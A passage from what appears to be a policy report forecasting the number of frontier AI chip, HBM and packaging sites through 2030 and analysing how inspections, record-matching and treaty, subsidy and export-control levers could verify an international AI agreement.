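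An agreement can still count chips mainly at the packaging stage. But a list of TSMC's plants in Taiwan would soon be incomplete, and a packager with a suitable building could open a new line within a year or so of ordering its tools. The best safeguard against undeclared plants is probably to have SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron report where they deliver each HBM stack. These reports would reveal a new packaging plant when its first memory arrived, even if its owner hadn't declared it, unless the plant used Chinese or smuggled HBM.

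## How many sites and declarants there may be by 2030

Outside China, about 17 sites handle a meaningful share of frontier AI chips or their parts in late 2026, and by the end of 2030 there will probably be about 28. The number of companies that would have to declare them will probably grow more slowly, from about five to seven, and the number of host states will probably rise from four to five or six.

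These totals come from a list of projects, each with a probability that it will matter by a given date. The probabilities are judgments based partly on evidence of how often chipmakers open plants late.

### How often announced plants open late

Most of the dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), and the rest from company announcements.

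| Project | First target | Outcome or latest date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 2024 | Late 2024 | None |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 | About 1 year |
| TSMC Kumamoto, second fab | End of 2027 | 2028 | Up to 1 year |
| Amkor, Arizona | 2027 | 2028 | About 1 year |
| Samsung, Taylor | 2024 | 2026 | About 2 years |
| Micron, New York | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 | About 2 years |
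| Intel, Ohio | 2025 or 2026 | 2030 or 2031 | 4–6 years |
| Intel, Germany | – | Cancelled | – |
| Intel, Poland | – | Cancelled | – |

Only one of the nine projects met its first target date. Four are within about a year of it, and six within about two. Most of the seven surviving projects haven't opened yet and could slip again. Projects in trouble get more attention, though, so the list probably overstates the industry's problems.

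A broader count found a smaller share of projects delayed. TrendForce's *Nearly 40% of Major Manufacturing Projects Reportedly Face Delays* (2024) cites a Financial Times review of $220 billion in projects that companies announced in the first year after two US subsidy laws passed. Two years after the laws passed, about $84 billion, or 38%, was late or on hold. That count includes clean energy plants, and many of the projects not yet delayed still had time to fall behind.

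A reasonable discount lies between the two records. For a plant under construction at a new location, the forecast assumes a 40% chance of volume production by the end of the scheduled year, 60% a year later and 75% two years later. It assumes higher chances for plants next to their owner's main fabs in Taiwan or South Korea.

Future delays could be shorter or longer than past ones. The Congressional Research Service attributes past delays to waits for federal money, too few skilled workers, weak customer demand and environmental reviews. The largest projects are no longer waiting for subsidies, and demand is now much stronger. But labor may get scarcer, because more projects are competing for the same crews. Companies also have a reason to break ground now even if they plan to build slowly, because a 35% US tax credit applies only to plants whose construction begins before the end of 2026.

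Industry-wide forecasts have the same weakness. In 2023 the equipment makers' association SEMI expected chipmakers to open 82 new fabs and lines for 12-inch wafers between 2023 and 2026, or about 20 a year. It now expects 13 worldwide to produce their first silicon in 2026, according to 이 (2026), *미국, 반도체 제조 강국 복귀 가속…12인치 장비 지출 2배 이상으로 늘린다*. Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026) reports that SEMI expects 23 in 2027. Enough may have opened before 2026 to make up the difference, but some of the 23 could well be fabs that were originally expected by 2026.

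### Listing the projects

A site counts here if it handles at least 1% of the world's frontier accelerators, or of the logic dies or HBM for them. The probability that a plant will count is the chance that it is open multiplied by the chance that it does enough of this work once open. TSMC's second Kumamoto fab is due in 2028, so it has a 40% chance of being open by the end of that year and a 75% chance by the end of 2030. If it has a 60% chance of making enough accelerator dies once open, the probability that it will count is about 25% by the end of 2028 and 45% by the end of 2030.

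Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of sites. Where a row covers several sites, the figure is the expected number among them, so it can be above 1.

| Logic sites outside China | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Fab 18, Tainan | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TSMC Fabs 20 and 22 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| TSMC Arizona | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Another TSMC site in Taiwan | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
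| TSMC Kumamoto | 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Samsung, South Korea | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Samsung, Taylor | 0 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Intel, Arizona | 0 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Intel, elsewhere | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Rapidus | 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Terafab, or TSMC in Texas | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| **Expected total** | **3.9** | **5.3** | **7.3** |

Intel's and Samsung's probabilities depend mainly on whether they win customers, since both already run suitable fabs. The Texas figure is low because neither project would reach volume production before 2031 if it moved at the pace of TSMC's first Arizona fab.

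| HBM sites outside China | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven existing sites | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| SK Hynix, Yongin | 0 | 0.65 | 0.9 |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | 0 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Micron, Singapore | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Micron, Idaho | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Micron, New York | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Expected total** | **7.2** | **9.4** | **10.5** |

Micron expects the first wafers from Idaho in the second half of 2027, according to Industrial Info Resources. Micron could use them for ordinary DRAM, so the figure for Idaho is well below 1.

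| Packaging sites outside China | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taiwan | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| TSMC, Arizona | 0 | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| ASE and SPIL, Taiwan | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Amkor, South Korea | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Amkor, Arizona | 0 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Samsung, South Korea | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Intel, New Mexico | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Intel, Malaysia | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Rapidus and others | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
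| **Expected total** | **6.5** | **10.2** | **13.0** |

This table counts only places that join processor dies to HBM. It is the least certain of the three because packagers rarely say which buildings they use for that step and can add it to other buildings fairly quickly.

Few plants are likely to join these lists late, because a new chip plant takes two to five years to become operational, according to *Information on Projects Funded to Strengthen U.S. Supply Chain* (2025) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Outside Taiwan, a logic fab that hasn't started construction by the end of 2027 has little chance of counting by 2030.

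### The combined forecast

If the projects were independent, the standard deviation of the total would be:

SD = √Σp(1 − p)

For logic in 2030 this is about 1.3 sites. But the projects all depend on AI spending, so they are likely to succeed or fail together. The ranges below are therefore wider than the formula gives and are meant to cover about 80% of outcomes. Each cell lists the number of sites, declarants (counted by parent company) and host states, in that order.

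| Stage | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 3–5; 1–2; 2–3 | 4–7; 1–3; 2–4 | 5–10; 2–4; 3–4 |
| HBM | 7–8; 3; 3–4 | 8–11; 3; 4–5 | 9–12; 3; 4–5 |
| Packaging | 5–9; 1–4; 1–3 | 8–13; 3–5; 2–4 | 9–17; 3–6; 3–5 |
| **All stages outside China** | **15–20; 4–6; 4–5** | **20–29; 5–8; 4–6** | **22–37; 6–9; 5–6** |
| China, counted separately | 4–8; 4–7; 1 | 6–14; 5–10; 1 | 8–20; 6–11; 1 |

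The combined totals are smaller than the sums of the counts for each stage because some campuses, companies and states appear at more than one stage. Samsung, for example, makes both logic chips and HBM in Pyeongtaek.

China gets a separate row because most of its accelerators fall outside the definition of a frontier chip. There is too little evidence on individual Chinese plants to give each a probability, so the row gives only rough ranges. With China included, there would be about 40 sites and 15 declarants in 2030.

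The number of sites is likely to grow much more slowly than headlines about new fabs suggest. *89 fabs by 2030, 50 more by 2035* (Han, 2026) reports a SEMI executive's count of nearly 89 fabs planned or under construction for 2026–2030, but most of them will make other kinds of chips or stand on campuses that already count as sites. TSMC alone planned nine phases of wafer fabs and packaging plants in 2026, according to Reuters' *TSMC says global chip market to hit $1.5 trillion by 2030* (2026).

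Output will grow faster than the number of sites. SEMI (2025) forecast that world capacity at 2 nm and below would rise from under 200,000 wafers per month in 2025 to over 500,000 in 2028. Much of that growth will be at TSMC's Fabs 20 and 22, which already count as sites.

### Three scenarios for 2030

An expected count hides how different the possible outcomes are. The shares below are illustrations, and N is the effective number of producers.

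| | TSMC stays dominant | Allied second sources succeed | China builds a full supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic shares | TSMC 92%, Samsung 5%, Intel 3% | TSMC 65%, Samsung 17%, Intel 15%, Rapidus 3% | TSMC 68%, SMIC 14%, Hua Hong 6%, Huawei 5%, Samsung 4%, Intel 3% |
| N, logic | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| HBM shares | SK Hynix 45%, Samsung 35%, Micron 20% | SK Hynix 40%, Samsung 35%, Micron 25% | SK Hynix 40%, Samsung 32%, Micron 18%, CXMT 8%, XMC 2% |
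| N, HBM | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Packaging shares | TSMC 80%, ASE 8%, Amkor 7%, Intel 5% | TSMC 55%, Intel 15%, Amkor 13%, ASE 12%, Samsung 5% | TSMC 62%, three Chinese firms 20%, four others 18% |
| N, packaging | 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Logic sites | 5–6 | 8–11 | 9–13, including 4–7 in China |
| Probability (judgment) | 70% | 30% | 35%, alongside either of the others |

**TSMC stays dominant** if the large US designers choose it again for the chips they will ship in 2029 and 2030. They could do so if Intel's and Samsung's yields on large dies remain poor. A fall in AI spending would have the same effect, since TSMC would then have enough capacity for every customer. Packaging still becomes slightly less concentrated.

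**Second sources succeed** if at least one of those designers commits a high-volume accelerator to Intel or Samsung by about the end of 2027. A later decision probably wouldn't bring large volumes by 2030. Both companies have the basic technology. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) reports that both had 2 nm-class products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, and it didn't expect TSMC's first until the third. But those products were PC and phone processors, which have much smaller dies than accelerators.

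**China builds a full chain** if CXMT raises its HBM yield to around 50% and SMIC's process spreads to several other fabs. This doesn't require EUV. *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does* (Yu 2026) describes a "near-frenzied" expansion aimed at controlling critical nodes. The table assumes that Chinese fabs process 50,000 of the world's 200,000 accelerator wafers per month. Their chips would be weaker, so this quarter of the wafers might provide only 5% of the world's new AI computing power. Measured by computing power, N for logic would be about 1.3.

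China's plants would hardly affect the concentration of chip production in 2030 if it is measured by computing power, but they would roughly double the number of logic sites. An agreement's drafters would therefore have to decide which measure to use.

### If weaker chips come into scope

All these counts assume a threshold at the 5 nm family. That threshold may need to change, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated the gain at about sixfold a year.

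Suppose a new chip is R times as fast as an older one, and algorithms become g times as efficient each year. The time until the older chip can do what the new one does today is:

t = ln(R) / ln(g)

According to Nvidia's specifications, the 4 nm-class H100 is about 3.2 times as fast as the 7 nm A100 at a common type of AI arithmetic, and about 7.9 times as fast as the 16 nm-family V100. With sixfold gains each year, the A100 would match today's H100 in about eight months and the V100 would in about 14. With threefold gains, they would take about 13 and 23 months.

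This exaggerates how useful old chips would be. For the same amount of raw computation, V100s use about 3.4 times as much power as H100s, and the larger cluster they require is harder to connect. Newer chips also benefit from better algorithms, so the most capable systems would still run on them. A rule that targets only the leading systems could keep its threshold at 5 nm or even raise it, but a rule meant to keep a fixed dangerous capability out of reach would have to lower its threshold repeatedly.

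Lowering it would bring in many more fabs. The next table gives the number of fabs that can make logic on the listed nodes in late 2026, whether or not they make accelerators, so its first row is higher than the forecast above.

| Scope | Sites added | Total sites | Declarants added | Host states added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm and newer | Four TSMC sites; Intel in Arizona, Oregon and Ireland; Samsung in Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, and Taylor if it is running | 9–10 | TSMC, Intel, Samsung | Taiwan, US, South Korea, Ireland |
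| 7 nm class | TSMC Fab 15; Intel in Israel; SMIC South; Hua Hong Fab 6 and Huawei's Guanlan fab if they are running | 12–15 | SMIC, possibly Hua Hong and Huawei | China, Israel |
| 14 and 16 nm class | TSMC in Tainan (Fab 14) and Nanjing; Samsung in Giheung and Austin; GlobalFoundries in New York; UMC in Tainan | 18–21 | GlobalFoundries, UMC | None |

Moving the declaration threshold from 5 nm to 14 nm would roughly double the number of declarable logic sites at once, and TSMC's German fab could add another site and host state by 2030. The step from 5 nm to 7 nm adds fewer fabs but is politically harder, because it brings in China's main AI chip plants.

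Capacity also becomes less concentrated as the scope widens to include older nodes. Taiwan had 80% of world capacity on EUV nodes but 68% at 16/14 nm and below, according to TrendForce figures in van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*. Its share of all foundry capacity was about 46%. An industry report relayed by SemiWiki projects that China's share of that total will grow from 21% in 2024 to 30% by 2030.

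If the rule still covered only chips with HBM, the list of memory plants would stay the same. Using old logic nodes doesn't make HBM easier to produce, so requiring HBM would exclude many low-end chips.

### Published forecasts of regional capacity

Published forecasts give each region's share of capacity, which helps check the geography, but they don't count sites. TrendForce's March 2025 forecast, which put the US at 22% by 2030, also had Taiwan falling from 71% in 2021 to 58% and South Korea from 12% to 7%, according to SemiMedia's *US advanced semiconductor capacity share projected to exceed 22% by 2030* (2025). By December, SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025) was reporting TrendForce figures of 28% for the US and 55% for Taiwan.

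The US Commerce Department expected the United States to make 20% of the world's leading-edge logic chips by 2030, according to GAO. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), from the US chip industry's trade association, SIA, forecast 28% by 2032.

The US starting point depends on which chips count as advanced. SIA, which counts only logic below 10 nm, says the US had none of the advanced capacity in 2022. TrendForce says it had 11% in 2021, but its advanced category appears to start at 16/14 nm, which Intel and GlobalFoundries were already making in the US.

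A rough count of fab phases fits these forecasts. If TSMC has 28 phases at 5 nm and below in 2030, with four in Arizona, and its rivals have the equivalent of nine or ten, with five in the US, the US would have about 24% of the total. The US share of accelerator dies would probably be lower, because Intel uses most of its capacity for its own processors.

Equipment spending is a reason to doubt the higher forecasts. SEMI expects the Americas' share of spending on 12-inch fabs to rise from 12% in 2026 to 18% in 2029. Those figures include memory and older nodes, and American projects lean toward advanced logic, so a share of 20–25% in advanced logic is still plausible. Reaching 28% by 2030 would require most of the announced US fabs to open on time, which is unlikely given past delays.

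Forecasts of China's share of advanced chip production look too low. Le reports that SIA's study projected a share of only 2% for mainland China in chips below 10 nm by 2032. If Chinese fabs have 60,000–110,000 wafers per month of 7 nm-class capacity at the end of 2028, that would already be 4–8% of the 1.4 million that SEMI expects worldwide at 7 nm and below.

### What would change the forecast most

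A fall in AI spending would change the number of sites more than any other event in the industry. If it halved the chance of every site that isn't already certain, the expected number of sites outside China in 2030 would drop from about 28 to about 22.

An accelerator order for Intel would be the clearest sign of change in logic-chip production. If Google, Nvidia, Amazon or AMD announced that Intel would make one of its high-volume accelerators, the estimated probability that Intel's Arizona fab will count as a site in 2030 would rise from 0.5 to about 0.9. Intel's packaging plants in New Mexico and Malaysia would also become more likely to count. If no such order appears by the end of 2027, 0.2 would be a better estimate for the fab.

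The best evidence on packaging would be regular shipments of finished accelerators that ASE or Amkor had assembled from separate dies and HBM. Announcements of new buildings are weaker evidence, since the buildings might be used only for the later steps. In China, a full domestic supply chain would be much more likely if independent teardowns showed CXMT's HBM in several companies' accelerators.

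The choice of scope could affect the count more than all of these. Setting the threshold at 14 nm instead of 5 nm would immediately add about ten logic fabs, while no single company's success adds more than a few sites by 2030.

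## How verification weakens as producers multiply

An agreement that included China would probably have to cover about 40 sites and 15 declarants by the end of 2030. Inspectors could visit that many sites, but it would be harder to show that every declaration was accurate and that no site was undeclared. Both tasks become harder as the number of producers grows.

### Matching wafers, memory and packages

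Each plant would first declare its capacity, products and output. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes three ways to produce AI chips in secret and suggests checks for each:

| Route | Possible checks |
|---|---|
| A declared fab reports too little output | Instruments on the machines or their power supply; purchase records for materials; monitoring of everything that leaves the site |
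| A declared fab runs undeclared machines | Inspections for extra machines; comparison of the building with its declared layout; purchase records for machines |
| Someone builds an undeclared fab | Satellites and other intelligence; suppliers' sales records; inspections of suspect places |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also propose cameras, inventory audits and staff interviews. They think fab inspections could start within a year, but only if governments cared as much about AI risks as the US did about security after the September 11 attacks. They call their assumptions very optimistic.

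Inspectors can also compare one plant's records with another's. Suppose a fab declares 10,000 wafers per month for an accelerator with two processor dies and eight HBM stacks. Each wafer has room for 60 dies, and the declared yield is 80%.

Accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × yield / dies per accelerator

The fab should supply 480,000 good dies a month, enough for 240,000 accelerators, and memory makers should deliver the 1.92 million HBM stacks those accelerators need. The three sets of records should agree once inspectors allow for inventory, packaging losses and the weeks between production steps.

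Yield is the easiest of these numbers to falsify. If the true yield were 82%, the fab could report 12,000 good dies a month as scrap. Those dies would be enough for 72,000 accelerators a year, and a difference of two percentage points wouldn't look suspicious. But the extra accelerators would also need 576,000 HBM stacks, so inspectors might detect the diversion in the memory records. They could also count the rejected dies and watch the fab destroy them.

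Checks can continue after the chips leave the factory. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a directory of who owns each AI chip, so that inspectors can pick chips at random and ask to see them. Baker gives a formula for the number they need to check in each round:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

Here p is the desired chance of noticing a violation, M is the number of missing chips and N is the number in the directory. With 20 million chips listed, inspectors would need to check about 460 for a 90% chance of noticing that 100,000 were missing, or about 4,600 if only 10,000 were missing. That is manageable, but inspectors can sample only listed chips, and chips from an undeclared plant have no entry in the directory.

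### What each new site, company and state adds

A new site mainly adds inspection work. According to Baker, the International Atomic Energy Agency does about 2,900 inspections a year. Monthly visits to 40 chip sites would come to 480 a year, or about a sixth of that. Some fabs might need inspectors on site all the time, but the cost would still be small for an industry that spends $20 billion on a single plant.

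Inspecting data centers is much more work than inspecting chip plants. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider frequent, full inspections of the world's millions of AI chips infeasible. That is a good reason to count chips at the few dozen plants that make them.

Each new company adds a separate set of records, and the number of possible routes between plants grows faster than the number of plants. In the forecast for producers outside China, about 11 logic and HBM sites could ship to six or seven packaging sites in 2026, for about 70 possible routes. In 2030, about 18 could ship to 13, for about 230. Companies will never use most of these routes, and shipments between two TSMC plants appear in one company's books. But to check shipments between companies, the authority would need matching serial numbers, a common definition of scrap, and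 permission from rivals to compare their confidential figures.

Each new host state adds its own laws and terms of access. Under its older agreements, the IAEA had to give 24 hours' notice of some inspections, while states that accept a later, stricter protocol allow two hours or less. A chip authority with six or seven host states could face similar differences. Scher and Thiergart favor international export controls on chipmaking equipment partly because the controls would reduce the number of governments that have to take part.

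### Why a producer with 1% of output matters

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out an actively concealed data center with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI has counted about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. A producer that made 1% of them, or about 200,000, could fill at least two such data centers if its chips were as fast as the H100.

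That condition matters because Epoch AI's total counts chips, while the range for hidden data centers measures computing power. At the speeds given earlier, 200,000 chips like the A100 would equal about 62,000 H100s, and 200,000 like the older V100 would equal about 25,000, both still within the range. The 20.2 million total is also cumulative, so a producer with 1% of current output would probably need at least a year to make 200,000 chips.

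Making AI accelerators wouldn't require a large fab. With 60 dies per wafer, a 50% yield and two dies per accelerator, each wafer provides enough dies for 15 accelerators. Making 200,000 accelerators in a year would take about 1,100 wafers per month, around a twentieth of what TSMC first planned for Arizona. Making 10,000 would take fewer than 700 wafers, less than four days' output from Rapidus's planned first line.

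A list of sites that covers 95% of output is useful for describing the industry but too short for verification, because the other 5% would be about a million chips. An agreement that exempted pilot lines and risk production could also miss enough chips for a large hidden data center.

However, a small producer needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as logic dies. Its 200,000 accelerators would use about 1.6 million HBM stacks at eight each. Delivery reports from the three big memory makers would reveal such a buyer, but one with its own source of memory would be much harder to track.

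### The chance that the whole list is right

Suppose the authority has the same chance, p, of covering each site correctly, meaning it knows the site exists and has an accurate figure for its output. If mistakes at different sites are independent, the chance that it covers all n sites correctly is pⁿ. The table uses the forecast of 17 sites outside China in 2026 and 28 in 2030, or about 40 with China included.

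| Chance that each site is right | 10 sites | 17 sites | 28 sites | 40 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| 99% | 90% | 84% | 75% | 67% |
| 95% | 60% | 42% | 24% | 13% |

To have a 90% chance of getting all 40 sites right, the authority could accept an error rate of only about 0.26% per site, compared with about 1% if there were ten sites.

Adding sites doesn't necessarily increase the average amount of output that goes missing. If all sites are the same size, a mistake at one of ten puts 10% of output in doubt, while a mistake at one of 40 puts only 2.5% in doubt. But if total output is 20 million chips, 2.5% is 500,000, so a single mistake still matters.

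Errors at different sites are often related. A company that falsifies its central records could mislead inspectors at all its plants. If the 40 sites belong to 15 declarants, and each declarant's sites are either all right or all wrong, the chance that all 40 are right rises from 67% to 86%. But a single failure can be far larger, especially at TSMC.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reason that a violator will pick the route with the lowest chance of detection, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors had a 99% chance of catching a violation at each of 39 sites but a 50% chance at the 40th, a violator would choose the 40th and face a 50% chance of being caught. The exception is a violator who spreads small violations over many sites. If 20 packaging sites each hid 5,000 accelerators, the total would be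 100,000. Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check lower than the limit for the whole agreement, for example at half.

Additional checks help only if they are independent. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of violations will together catch 99%. If both depend on the same falsified shipping record, they may catch no more than one would. Comparing a packager's records with an unrelated memory maker's is therefore more useful than comparing two sets of records from the same company.

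### What Koopmanschap and Barten expect to fail first

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any place with enough capacity to violate an agreement must be under control. They divide this into three problems:

- **Preventing escape from control.** Monitored facilities must not use their chips for forbidden work.
- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition.** New chips must go only to monitored facilities.
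- **Detecting hidden capacity.** The authority must find existing chips that nobody has declared.

The first problem received the most attention in eight proposals for AI agreements. Six of the eight included tracking chip production, but only three included fab inspections.

Koopmanschap and Barten then asked whether each solution would still work if smaller amounts of computing power became dangerous. They expect the first two problems to remain manageable. As a last resort, an authority could cut power to a monitored data center or halt chip production. They consider a halt feasible because few plants and suppliers are involved, and think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years.

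Searching for hidden data centers would probably be the first verification method to fail. A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. In one analysis, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. The cooling for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

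Sales records also leave some chips untraced. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its data to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure depends on a single analysis and that their range for deliberately hidden data centers is very uncertain.

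Fab controls would also weaken if older chips became dangerous, because simpler fabs can make them. But Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a secret fab would still be larger and easier to find than the data centers that would be dangerous at that point, so efforts to find hidden data centers would fail before efforts to find secret fabs.

The forecast mostly supports Koopmanschap and Barten's view that the supply chain will stay concentrated. Outside China, the number of declarants rises only from about five to seven by 2030, and TSMC will probably still make most of the logic dies. Packaging is the main exception. Koopmanschap and Barten write that TSMC's CoWoS has no alternative of comparable scale or yield, but ASE, Amkor and Intel could have a meaningful share of packaging by 2028.

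A halt would also remain technically possible with 40 sites. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab has shut down. Confirming a shutdown is much easier than confirming how many chips a working fab makes.

Koopmanschap and Barten's order of failure is probably right for secret plants but less convincing for publicly known ones. A government can refuse inspections without hiding anything, and production controls then fail at that plant however high the threshold is. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of their analysis but accept that these may cause trouble before the technical limits do.

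A refusal would also make hidden computing harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes to a monitored facility, the authority has to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. An untracked producer would add chips every year, so the authority would have to keep searching.

### Could an undeclared fab stay unknown?

A new logic fab for frontier chips would be very hard to hide. Construction takes years, and ASML would know who ordered the EUV machines. A large fab can draw around 100 megawatts, ten times the level at which satellites reliably find data centers. It also needs thousands of workers, some with rare skills. Scher and Thiergart think tracking critical equipment such as EUV machines could probably prevent covert chip production for years.

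That safeguard is weaker in China, where SMIC makes chips without EUV. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists customs records among the ways to detect violations, but notes that a country can evade this check by making its own chips. It recommends combining several methods because none is foolproof.

Finding a fab also doesn't reveal what it makes. Outsiders know where Huawei's Guanlan plant and Hua Hong's Fab 6 are, but not how many 7 nm chips either makes, if any. The most likely omission from a list of logic fabs is therefore a known plant with an undeclared product. New HBM and packaging lines inside existing plants are even easier to miss.

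The IAEA's history suggests that inspectors would need help from intelligence agencies. Baker examined the four states where the agency had investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities: Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria. The agency's routine procedures did not provide the main lead in any of them. In three, it learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War.

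Harack and colleagues add that a government may keep quiet about a violation to protect its sources. At least one intelligence service would probably discover an undeclared frontier fab before the fab reached volume production. But the authority might hear about it much later, or without proof it could show to other members.

### One holdout or many partners

A simple calculation suggests that one uncooperative producer can leave more chips uncounted than many cooperative ones. Suppose 40 cooperative sites have equal output, and each has a 1% chance of misleading inspectors and hiding a tenth of its chips. On average, 0.1% of world output would go uncounted. A producer that refused all monitoring would leave as much uncounted if it made only 0.1% of world output. If Chinese plants provided 5% of new AI computing power in 2030, as in the scenario where China builds a full supply chain, and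 refused all monitoring, the uncounted share would be 50 times as large.

An open holdout is arguably less dangerous than a trusted member that cheats, because other states know about the holdout and can plan for it. They can estimate its output from equipment sales and teardowns, and its chips may be several years behind. But these estimates can be poor, as they already are for China's 7 nm-class capacity, and they don't show who has the chips.

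A holdout also gives buyers a way to avoid monitoring, and gives governments that accepted inspections a reason to reconsider. The last resort, halting production, no longer works either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting AI chip production at plants that the authority can't track, but a state that hasn't joined has no duty to comply.

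The first uncooperative producer is likely to weaken verification more than dozens of new plants in cooperative states, unless it is very small or depends on cooperative suppliers. A Chinese refusal to take part, for example, would matter more than all the new fabs in Arizona, Texas and Japan. For now, members could limit the damage by withholding high-bandwidth memory (HBM), since Chinese companies can't yet make enough of their own. That leverage will shrink as the Chinese memory maker CXMT improves its yields.

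## Whether a declaration duty could be fixed early

Most of the plants that will make frontier AI chips in 2030 already exist or are under construction. Governments could still bring in a declaration duty before the rest open, though they would have to agree on it soon.

An agreement signed now would need at least five governments: Taiwan, the United States, South Korea, Japan and China. The forecast adds only one or two more by 2030, most likely Singapore and perhaps Malaysia, so the growing number of governments is a weak reason to sign early.

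A better reason to fix the duty early is that a company has less to defend before it starts production. Rapidus and Terafab don't sell accelerators yet. If the duty exists when they open, they will follow the same rules as TSMC, and nobody will have to reopen the agreement. If they open first, each can ask for an exemption, probably with its government's support. Preparation also takes time. Scher and Thiergart include tracking the chip supply chain among the measures whose development has to start early.

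A rule set early may be wrong. A 2025 list of sites would probably have left out TSMC's second Kumamoto fab, and a rule that covered only chips with standard HBM could miss Huawei's Ascend 950PR. An early duty should therefore describe plants by what they can make, and leave the exact threshold to an annex that members can revise without a new treaty.

### Treaty clauses

Member states could agree that every present and future chip plant above the threshold must report, then write the duty into national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention works similarly. Its members have declared 97 production facilities, and the US passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply.

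A treaty clause covers the most plants, but it can take years to enter into force. START I, a nuclear arms treaty between the US and the Soviet Union, was signed in July 1991 and entered into force in December 1994. With the same delay, an agreement signed at the end of 2027 would take effect in spring 2031, when most of the new plants in the forecast will already be running. START I may have been unusually slow because the Soviet Union broke up before it took effect. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned intermediate-range missiles, entered into force about six months after signing. Signatories could also exchange declarations before ratification. A clause doesn't bind states that stay out, and members can withdraw.

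### Subsidies, tariffs and permits

A government that subsidizes a fab can ask for reports in return, without a treaty. The US CHIPS Act already bars companies that take its grants from substantially expanding advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. A reporting condition of the same length in a 2027 grant would run to 2037.

The best American opportunity to impose a declaration duty is the 35% tax credit, which is worth up to $7 billion on a $20 billion fab but only if construction begins before the end of 2026. Unless Congress extends the credit, a condition adopted next year will come too late for new projects. Japan has more time, because Rapidus still needs about ¥2.6 trillion and may ask the state for some of it. Taiwan's government must approve TSMC's large transfers abroad, such as the $20 billion for Arizona in July, and could make declarations from the new overseas fabs a condition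 of approval.

The US could also tie reporting to the duty-free import quotas in its trade agreement with Taiwan, although the quotas will be worth little until the US imposes a broad chip tariff. Companies need permits even if they want no public money, but governments lose most of the leverage that permits give them once the plant opens.

All these conditions are national, so the government that collects the reports might not share them. A company can also avoid a subsidy condition by refusing the subsidy, which SpaceX and Tesla could probably afford to do.

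### The sale and servicing of tools

The Dutch government could refuse to license the export of an EUV machine until ASML's customer had declared the plant that would use it. The US and Japan could do the same for the etching, deposition and inspection tools that their companies sell. The plant's owner would then have to keep the declaration up to date to continue receiving parts and maintenance.

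A condition on servicing would cover machines sold before the rule began, because they need regular work and parts from ASML. A condition only on new sales, starting in January 2028, would miss the roughly 150 low-NA EUV machines that ASML expects to be able to build in 2026 and 2027. Those would be enough for ten large logic fabs if memory makers took none.

Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking chipmaking tools alongside chips would strengthen fab controls as dangerous AI comes to require less computing power. None of the eight proposals they compared includes both export controls on fab equipment and fab inspections. An authority needs both, because sales records show where a machine went but not how many chips it has processed.

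Conditions on tool sales would work poorly for packaging, where no single supplier controls the equipment. The three large HBM makers would have more influence if they delivered only to declared packaging plants. Conditions on tool sales are also weak against SMIC because export controls already prevent it from buying EUV machines. Members would have to offer SMIC something it can't get now.

### Purchase rules and building design

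Governments and cloud companies could refuse to buy accelerators unless the logic dies, HBM and packaging all came from declared plants. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon use most of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM, so they could pass the condition on to nearly every important supplier outside China.

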